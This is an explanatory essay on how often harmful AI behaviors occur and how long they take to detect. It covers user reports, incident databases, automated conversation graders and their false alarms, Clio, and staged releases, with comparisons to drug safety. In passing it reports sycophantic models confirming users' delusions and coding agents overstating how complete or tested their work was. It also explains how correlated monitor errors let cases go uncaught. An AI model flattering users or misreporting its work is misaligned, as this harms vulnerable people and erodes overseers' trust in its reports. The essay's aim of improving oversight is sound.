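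It is hard to say when OpenAI detected the pattern. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, reconstruct the public record:

- In August 2024, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o noted that some testers' language suggested they were forming a bond with the model.
- In March 2025, the company published a four-week randomized trial of how chatbot design affects users' emotions.
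- In May 2025, *Rolling Stone* ran the earliest press story the researchers could find about psychosis linked to ChatGPT.
- In August 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been closely tracking such personal uses for "the past year or so".

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and concluded that OpenAI had not seen how many disturbing conversations were taking place, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Both accounts may be true, because a company can know that a harm is possible, and even study it, without knowing how often it happens.

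Dai, Raji and colleagues compare the two cases and note that many of the delusions had built up over weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them and no single rollback would have resolved them. They also speculate that the response was slower because people told these stories in Reddit threads and magazine features. These describe one person's experience at length, which makes a pattern harder to see than it is in thousands of similar posts on X.

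### How early could outsiders have seen it?

Dai, Garcia and colleagues collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. They sorted the posts with a program that derived the topics from the posts themselves. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about companionship or attachment rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward at the release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. However, the researchers allowed trends to change only on the dates of 12 major releases, so their analysis could not have dated the turn to any other day.

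They then replayed the posts in order, using sequential tests. Their method, PuLSE, works as follows:

1. Learn 64 topics from the first 16 weeks of posts.
2. Check each day how well these topics describe the new posts. If the error is significantly more than 5% above its original level, learn a fresh set of topics from all the posts so far.
3. Choose topics that might matter, such as therapy, and note how common each has been up to then.
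4. Raise an alarm when a topic is significantly more than 5% above its earlier level, with an overall false-alarm risk of 10%.

The earliest alarm for therapy came on October 29, 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o but more than four months before the emails to Altman.

The date of the alarm depended heavily on how the program had defined its topics. By March 2023 it had learned a topic about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but a test based on that early version never raised an alarm. A broader topic, medical and psychological advice, triggered one later than October. Gratitude toward ChatGPT triggered one at about the same time, but few people would have treated gratitude as a warning. The researchers also chose to watch therapy already knowing the outcome, so October 2024 is the earliest an alarm could have come, not when a typical monitor would have raised one.

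An alarm would have shown that more people were posting about therapy, but not whether anyone had been harmed. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% also described positive effects of ChatGPT, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone would still have had to read the posts to find the troubling ones.

Posts are also a poor guide to how common something is. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of complaints about the new model involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI's researchers had estimated that such uses made up about 2% of messages. The number of posts did not grow with the forum's membership. As ChatGPT's use multiplied, each post came to represent more conversations, so s fell because the effort spent looking did not keep up with use.

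### Faults that looked like ordinary complaints

Two sets of faults at Anthropic have more exact dates, though they made answers worse rather than dangerous. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025. Users complained within days, but staff could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. Two more bugs appeared around that time. On August 29, a routine change increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix for the misrouting on September 4.

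The misrouting rate was 0.8%, which is 8,000 times one in a million. By the rule of three, about 375 requests give a 95% chance of including a misrouted one, so Anthropic had enough exposure almost immediately. Detection was delayed because the company did not recognize the fault. Its tests missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different systems, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a change made that day.

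The misrouting also affected a much larger share of people than of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

A similar combination of problems followed in spring 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. On March 4, the company reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default, then reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. After that hour, the model lost its earlier reasoning at every turn and became forgetful. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse, and withdrew it on April 20.

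Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The forgetfulness bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and an unrelated change hid it from most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Sorting complaints by symptom and circumstance might have separated the faults sooner, but few complaint forms would record how long a session had been idle.

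Measuring a pattern does not always lead to a response. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but staff did not find the level alarming.

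The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time staff compared ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others, so a simple disproportionality analysis was enough to point to the source. OpenAI then found that a reward used to train this personality had favored replies mentioning such creatures. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

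The goblin habit is harmless, but a dangerous one could persist in the same way. D would then have to include the time it takes to correct models already in training.

### Two medical cases

Doctors recognized myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart, as a rare side effect of COVID-19 vaccination within months of the start of US vaccination on December 14, 2020. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, doctors first noticed individual cases, and analysis of the national database singled out younger men only later. The betting test described earlier would have singled them out by March 23, 2021. The FDA added a warning about three months after that, on June 25, when Americans had received roughly 300 million doses. Doctors had good reason to suspect the vaccine because myocarditis is unusual in healthy young men and typically began within days of a dose.

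The heart risk of rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, took much longer to detect. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. Many of the people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. A trial published in November 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

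More exposure to rofecoxib would have done little to speed up the discovery of its risk, because investigators lacked a suitable comparison group. Mental health crises among chatbot users pose the same difficulty, because such crises also occur at some rate without chatbot use.

### Where reports get lost

Before a harm becomes a useful record, someone has to notice it, connect it with the product and report it, and someone else has to file it under the right heading. The recording probability is the product of the chances of these steps, each calculated among the cases that passed the one before:

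s = P(noticed) × P(linked) × P(reported) × P(coded correctly)

Suppose people notice 40% of occurrences, link 25% of those to the assistant and report 2% of the ones they link, and staff code half of the reports correctly. Then s is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. Perfect coding would double s and halve the average number of occurrences before the first record, from 1,000 to 500. Raising the chance of a report from 2% to 20% instead would cut that average to 100. These values are invented, but the weakest step generally has the most room for improvement.

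*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported reactions with those found by intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If 6% of reactions are reported, the first one reported is, on average, about the 17th to occur. It is about the 6th if 82% go unreported and the 50th if 98% do.

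Serious reactions were not consistently better reported than others. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious or severe reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. Studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs had a median rate of 85%. These figures exclude reactions that even intensive monitoring missed, so the true probability that a reaction is recorded is lower than they imply.

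Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, is very hard to overlook. Yet doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years to the national program, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. In most of the unreported cases, someone must have noticed the illness but not reported it. Reporting rates can be much higher, as at an Australian hospital cited in the same review, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

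Milder reactions may go unreported because health workers don't recognize them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, a survey of Finnish health professionals, found that 43 of the 55 who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had recognized one. But of the 77 who had reported at least one, only 39 said they always reported the reactions they recognized. *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting* (Shamim, Sharib and colleagues, 2016) found that 65.5% of the health workers surveyed in Pakistan had seen a drug reaction, and 57.4% of those had reported it to their hospital. Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own conduct, which may be too favorable.

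There seems to be no comparable measurement for chat assistants. The nearest figure is from the earlier estimate for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, which works out to one database entry for every 830 to 9,200 instances. This suggests that the rate of 1 in 1,000 used in the worked examples is not too pessimistic for public databases, although it is not a true reporting rate. A developer with a complaint button and its own logs may learn of a much larger share of instances.

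In the AI cases, the delays occurred at different steps. People with delusions often did not notice that anything was wrong. Anthropic received many complaints but was slow to link them to its own changes. In the Reddit study, people had written the posts, but the topics learned by March 2023 described them too poorly for the test to detect the rise, which is a failure at the coding step. A better complaint form would have helped in some of these cases but made almost no difference in others.

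### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents filter what gets recorded even further, because most entries begin as news stories. Abraham and colleagues measured this effect for self-driving vehicles, which have an independent record because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage each year. The researchers compared these collisions with the 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database described earlier.

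From 2019 to early 2025, the database's monthly incident count and the number of collisions companies reported to the state each month had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting the database's count by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Delay therefore explains little of the mismatch, which seems to arise mainly because journalists cover only some collisions. The database contained no incidents in 54% of the months compared, while companies reported at least one collision to the state every month.

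The researchers also used each record to label every month with a phase, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion". The labels agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They disagreed partly because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, someone with only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were becoming more or less frequent.

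The average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents should not be applied to other kinds of incidents. For deepfakes reported since 2021, the median delay was one day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late entries can dominate an average but have little effect on a median.

A count of incidents alone cannot show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. Suppose a database lists 10 incidents one year and 20 the next. If use and the share of incidents that journalists cover both stayed the same, the rate of incidents per use doubled. If use tripled and that share stayed the same, the rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same but the share doubled, the rate did not change.

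California's mileage data remove one of these uncertainties. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was almost flat, while the number per million autonomous miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than growing danger. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data do not establish that the vehicles became safer.

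Even when we know how widely a product is used, we can't be sure how likely its harms are to be recorded. Serious drug reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Prescriptions must therefore have risen by about 40%, and reports per prescription by about 86%. We can't tell from these totals whether drugs became more dangerous or people became more willing to report reactions.

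### Collecting individual reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a different kind of public record, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. People affected by one AI system would report their experiences with it. An organization would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version. Incident databases mostly collect separate news events about many systems, so they offer little to combine beyond counts per category. The researchers know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

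The researchers give two American examples to support combining reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. Officials who run the national vaccine database, by contrast, look for unusual numbers of reports about each vaccine and have discovered several side effects that way. The two systems differ in many other ways, including their legal powers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

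Such a scheme could improve several steps that determine s. A visible place to report would help people who already suspect the assistant. Staff could link each report to a version and code it more accurately, because the report would concern a known system and might include the transcript. The scheme could also accept reports that cover weeks of conversation, and reports from relatives. Relatives might report problems that users don't recognize. For example, someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe is unlikely to complain about it, but their partner might.

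It would help less with harms that neither users nor their families recognize. No one has measured how much it would raise the recording probability for a chat assistant. The researchers also list uneven reporting as an unsolved problem.

A developer that runs the scheme itself knows when it changed its product, can gather more data and can repair the fault, but it may define the scheme too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts but cannot change the system. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect data on YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who did not speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. An outside body monitoring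 a chat assistant would also need the developer's figures on use by version and language.

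## What can automated monitoring of conversations catch?

A developer that stores its users' conversations can search them with a grader, as Williams and colleagues did, instead of waiting for complaints. The grader can flag conversations that users would never think to report.

The recording probability then becomes

s = share of conversations graded × sensitivity × share of flags checked

where *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the grader flags. A grader that reads 1% of conversations, flags 90% of the real cases and has every flag checked gives an s of 0.9%. That is nine times the 1 in 1,000 of the earlier examples, and it cuts the average number of occurrences before the first record from 1,000 to about 110.

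Some evidence suggests that automated monitoring finds cases people don't report. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, an automated monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents caught every incident that employees had reported, and others they had not. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar system at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where a language model labels a sample of posts every day to estimate how often users see forbidden content. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports alone would have given different results.

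### When almost every flag is false

Suppose a behavior occurs once in a million conversations and an assistant handles a billion conversations a day. There are then 1,000 real cases a day, and a grader with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. If the grader also has 99.9% *specificity*, meaning that it correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations, it wrongly flags about a million a day, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real.

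OpenAI describes the same difficulty in monitoring mental health conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If staff can check 1,000 randomly chosen flags a day, they will find about one real case a day. Each real case then has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being recorded, slightly worse than the 1 in 1,000 assumed for user reports, even though the grader flagged 90% of the cases. If reviewers also wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless conversations they read, they will record about 11 false cases for every real one.

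A second automated grader that reads only the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's. It keeps 810 of the 900 real cases, wrongly dismissing the other 90, and keeps about 1,000 of the million false alarms. Staff who check 1,000 of these 1,810 flags will find about 448 real cases, so s rises to 45%.

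### When two graders make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that two graders make errors independently, because some conversations confuse any grader. For example, a novelist's questions about poisons may look dangerous to both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that a grader's error rates are rarely uniform, and that a single pair of rates hides differences in difficulty between conversations.

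Suppose 0.2% of harmless conversations are confusing, and each grader wrongly flags 45% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. Each grader's overall specificity is still 99.9%. But most of the first grader's false alarms now come from confusing conversations, and the second grader also flags 45% of those.

| Setup | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Real cases among 1,000 flags checked |
|---|---|---|---|
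| One grader | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Two graders, independent errors | 810 | 1,000 | 448 |
| Two graders, same confusing conversations | 810 | 405,000 | 2 |

The second grader is almost useless in the last row, although its accuracy figures are the same as in the row above. A developer can find out which row applies by having people read 500 conversations that both graders flagged. About 224 of them will be real cases if the graders' errors are independent, but only about one will be if both graders err on the same conversations.

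A second grader also catches fewer missed cases when it makes the same errors as the first. If a developer flags every conversation that *either* grader finds suspicious, and the graders' misses are independent, only about 10 of the 1,000 real cases go unflagged. If both graders miss the same cases, 100 go unflagged, as with one grader.

Using models from different companies may help. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 graded sessions with coding agents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rechecked every case that Opus had called severe. Before deciding whether to overturn a ruling, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write the strongest argument that the misbehavior had not occurred. The recheck can remove false alarms but cannot catch severe cases that Opus missed.

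Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models using an OpenAI grader and worried that it might favor OpenAI's models. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the grader, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the test could not rule out a bias that both graders share. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three models missed fewer violations and raised fewer false alarms than a typical single model, which suggests that their errors were at least partly independent.

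### Why subtracting the false alarms fails

A developer that only wants to know the rate could try to correct for false alarms arithmetically. If r is the grader's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags), then

flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists devised for screening tests:

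p = (flagged share − f)/(r − f)

With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the formula correctly returns one in a million. If the developer mistakenly sets f to 0.099%, it returns 12 in a million. People would have to check about a billion harmless conversations to measure f with a standard error of one in a million.

False alarms are a smaller problem for more common behaviors, but they still matter. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are of forbidden content and the false-positive rate f is also 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. They therefore write the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, and correct the measured rate once f reaches about a tenth of it.

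### Estimating a rate from a limited number of reviews

The alternative is to have people label a sample and count only their labels. Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes the simplest version, in which staff review samples of what users saw on Facebook and Instagram. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million behavior, so reviewers need to look where cases are likely. They can sample high-scoring conversations at a higher rate than low-scoring ones, then weight each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents.

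Suppose the grader has flagged a million of the day's billion conversations, and reviewers read 5,000 from each group.

| Group | Conversations | Each reviewed one represents | Cases found | Estimated cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 million | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Not flagged | 999 million | 199,800 | 0 | 0 | 600,000 |

The flagged sample gives a useful estimate of how many cases the grader caught, but the unflagged sample puts only a loose limit on how many it missed. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 5,000 conversations is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 5,000. Reading more flagged conversations cannot lower the upper bound of 600,000 missed cases, because those cases are all among the unflagged conversations. If reviewers found a single case in the unflagged sample, the estimate would rise by about 200,000.

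A plain random sample of 10,000 would lower the upper bound on the total to 300,000, but it would almost certainly contain no cases to study. To show that the grader misses fewer than 1,000 cases a day, reviewers would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations and find nothing. A more capable model could read them instead. At 99.9% specificity, it would leave people about 3,000 false alarms to check. If its sensitivity were 90% and none of the conversations it flagged were real cases, the upper bound would be about 1,100 missed cases a day, counting only those the more capable model can recognize.

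Pinterest uses a continuous risk score instead of two groups. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance of selection. For conversations, each of which counts once, the first factor disappears. With the same number of labels, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

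Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that favored high scores more strongly. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the researchers made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate barely changed. In the simulations, 0.5% of items were violations, which is 5,000 times the rate of one in a million.

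A bad score can also make weighted sampling worse than random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested weighted sampling on programs that sort data or images into categories. On a breast cancer data set, it was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but dividing the data into groups and applying the weights within each group was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. This combination was about nine times as efficient on images of handwritten digits, but it did worse than weighting alone on another set of digits. The lowest error rate in these tests was 0.44%, so the results offer little guidance for very rare behaviors.

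### What developers have measured

The best-known results from searching production conversations are OpenAI's, published in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. It called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

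False alarms could account for much of these figures. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would by itself produce the reported per-message rate of psychosis or mania. The per-user figures are even more sensitive to false alarms, because each message is another chance for one. At about 26 messages per user per week, wrongly flagging one message in 37,000 would be enough to flag 0.07% of users. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate or a confidence interval with the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how much it had corrected for false alarms.

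OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) contained no new estimates. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by then, so the same shares would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in much more detail. The study analyzed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for *disempowerment potential*. It uses this term for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user hands moral judgments or important personal decisions to the model. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe.

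Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as the model confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the model had written and regretting it.

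Those intervals are narrow because the sample was large, but they cover only sampling error. To check the grader, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. With only 50 conversations per scale, even perfect agreement would be consistent with a false-positive rate of about 6%. Since Opus rated only 7% of all conversations, false positives could make up as much as 0.44% of the total, almost six times the measured 0.076%. The true error is probably far smaller, but the check was too small to show it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

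The check on Haiku was larger, covering 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus classified as moderate or severe on at least one scale. That would make the published rates somewhat too low, but it matters less than the uncertainty about false alarms.

This study also shows why a developer should not rely on complaints. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users gave lower ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they had adopted a distorted belief.

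More recently, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. The company kept those from about 639,000 different users and found that roughly 38,000 involved requests for personal guidance. An automated grader judged Claude's response sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would barely change these figures, though for a one-in-a-million behavior it would produce far more false alarms than real cases. A more serious concern is that people may disagree with the grader about what counts as sycophancy, and staff manually checked only a small subset of its decisions.

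The choice of users can affect the measured rate more than any of these errors. Transluce looked for coding agents that made their work sound more complete or better tested than it was. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions by its own staff. Sampling error alone would put the public rate between about 1.5% and 2.2%, so chance cannot explain the difference. The two groups may have used different models and done different kinds of work, and neither rate should be applied to coding agents in general.

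### Finding patterns that nobody has named

All these graders looked for behaviors that someone had already described. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns without a description. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries into clusters.
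3. A model reads samples from each cluster and gives it a title and a description.
4. The program arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

Analysts normally see only the descriptions. The models have instructions to omit private details, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster that still contains private information. Anthropic tested this on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Safety investigations skip the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and they allow a small number of authorized staff to trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

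Clio correctly categorized 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for guessing. Clustering conversations can also reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic concluded after investigating that they were working together.

Clio can also show where a grader fails. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's usual graders flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. The usual graders often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But the concern scores also came from a Claude model. If it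 made the same mistakes as the usual graders, the comparison would not reveal them.

Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, because it identifies only patterns that span many conversations. Cost is a smaller obstacle. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024, so a run on 50 million would have cost about $24,000. Those 50 million conversations would contain about 50 cases of a one-in-a-million behavior. But if Clio sorted the conversations into 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 10,000. Even if all 50 cases were in the same cluster, they would make up 0.5% of it, and its description would probably not mention them.

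Analysts are more likely to catch a rare harmful behavior if they narrow the search. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, it ran Clio only on conversations in which Claude used that ability. To narrow the search this way, analysts need some idea of where a new problem might appear.

### What the logs leave out

Clio cannot analyze the conversations of customers whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain. The published results from Clio and from Sharma and colleagues cover only consumer use, and OpenAI's replay study also left out business accounts. A flaw that mainly affects companies could therefore be common without appearing in any of these rates. So could a flaw in a downloadable model, because its developer usually has no logs to search.

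Even consumer conversations may not be available for long. When Sharma and colleagues wanted to see whether disempowerment had increased over the previous year, Anthropic no longer had the ordinary conversations, so they used more than 500,000 that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Moderate and severe cases had become more common, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, its users, or the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

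Conversation logs also don't show what happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they consider their rates of actual harm a lower bound. Because they examined each conversation separately, they would also have missed dependence that grew over dozens of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's study of personal guidance could not determine whether people followed Claude's advice, or whom they would have asked instead.

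A grader may also be less sensitive on kinds of conversations where nobody has tested it. Sharma and colleagues checked their main grader only on English conversations, so its accuracy in other languages is uncertain. Monitoring also misses any behavior that has no grader. Once someone describes the behavior, the developer can write a grader and run it on stored conversations. If the developer keeps conversations for 30 days and the flaw is six months old, it can measure the current rate but can't count the people affected in the first five months.

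## What monitoring would close the gap?

A developer can measure the gap between a flaw's appearance and its repair by counting how many times the behavior occurs before an effective response. If the developer detects the flaw at the first recorded occurrence, the expected count is 1/s + pquD. The developer can reduce this count by recording more of the occurrences, repairing the flaw faster, or limiting how many people use the model at first.

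The table compares these measures for a behavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations, on an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day. At full release, the behavior occurs ten times a day.

| Measure | Expected occurrences up to the first record | 95% wait for a record | Occurrences during the response delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1 in 1,000, D = 30 days) | 1,000 | 300 days | 300 | 1,300 |
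| Repair in 3 days | 1,000 | 300 days | 30 | 1,030 |
| Release to 1% of users | 1,000 | 30,000 days | 3 | 1,003 |
| Raise s to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 days | 300 | 310 |
| Raise s and repair in 3 days | 10 | 3 days | 30 | 40 |
| Raise s and release to 1% of users | 10 | 300 days | 3 | 13 |

In this example, better recording prevents far more harm than either of the other measures alone. If the system were used ten times as much, a faster repair or a limited release would matter more.

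The table assumes that the repair works completely. If it removes only 80% of the behavior, two occurrences a day continue, or 730 over the next year. The developer needs monitoring to discover that the repair was partial. With s at 1 in 10, there is a 95% chance of recording a remaining case within 15 days. With s at 1 in 1,000, reaching the same chance takes 1,500 days.

A developer could raise s to 1 in 10 by running a grader on 12% of conversations, if the grader flags 90% of real cases and someone checks every flag. This works only for behaviors that already have a grader. For a behavior that nobody has described, s still depends on complaints and open-ended audits, and may stay at 1 in 1,000 or lower.

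### Releasing to a few users first

No developer would keep a model at 1% of its users for 30,000 days, or even for 300. If the limited release lasts two weeks, users hold 14 million conversations, in which the behavior occurs 1.4 times on average. The chance of recording it is 0.14% if s is 1 in 1,000 and 13% if s is 1 in 10. The developer will probably release the model to everyone without knowing about the flaw, and almost all the harm will follow as before.

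A two-week stage is more useful for catching more common flaws. With s at 1 in 10, it has a 95% chance of revealing any behavior that occurs more often than about once in 467,000 conversations. A behavior at that rate would occur about 6,400 times during a 30-day repair at full release, but only 64 times at 1%. With s at 1 in 1,000, the stage reliably reveals only behaviors more common than about 1 in 4,700, and good testing before release should have found many of those.

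The developer should concentrate its monitoring on the first users and choose them at random, because volunteers may speak fewer languages than other users or use the model for different things. Even a trial with random users will expose only the behaviors the developer checks for. OpenAI first gave its flattering GPT-4o update to a small group, who liked it, so the trial did not expose the flattery as a problem.

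### How medicine watches new products

In drug safety, the closest equivalent to grading stored conversations is *active surveillance*, in which investigators search health records for a harm instead of waiting for reports. A 2007 law required the FDA to build such a system, called Sentinel. Its main component, ARIA, runs standard analyses on insurance claims, some of them linked to electronic health records. According to the Sentinel Initiative, these analyses often take months, while fully customized studies take several years.

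DIA's *FDA's Sentinel System Strategies for Expansion and Transformation* (2019) reports that the FDA could use Sentinel for more than 18 safety questions instead of requiring slower studies by manufacturers. But the FDA judged ARIA insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns (58%) between 2016 and 2024, mainly because of the limits of insurance data. For concerns that reviewers raised before approval, the figure was 165 of 187 (88%) between 2016 and 2021. Of 87 completed drug studies, 27 gave reassurance that no further action was needed and 10 informed changes to a drug's label.

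An insurance claim shows a harm only if a doctor diagnosed it and billed for it, much as a conversation log shows a harm only if it appears in the text. The FDA describes Sentinel as a complement to its older surveillance tools, which include spontaneous reports. AI developers are likely to need both log monitoring and reports from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, so the share may be different for harmful answers.

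Britain also monitors new medicines more closely than old ones. Since the 1970s it has marked them with a black triangle and asked doctors to report every suspected reaction to them, however minor. For established medicines, it asks mainly for reports of serious reactions. The European Union adopted a similar symbol in 2013. Closer monitoring makes sense because least is known about a drug when it is new, but it depends on doctors sending in reports. In the 1990s, British family doctors sent the regulator only about 9% of the suspected reactions to new drugs that they had recorded for a separate monitoring program.

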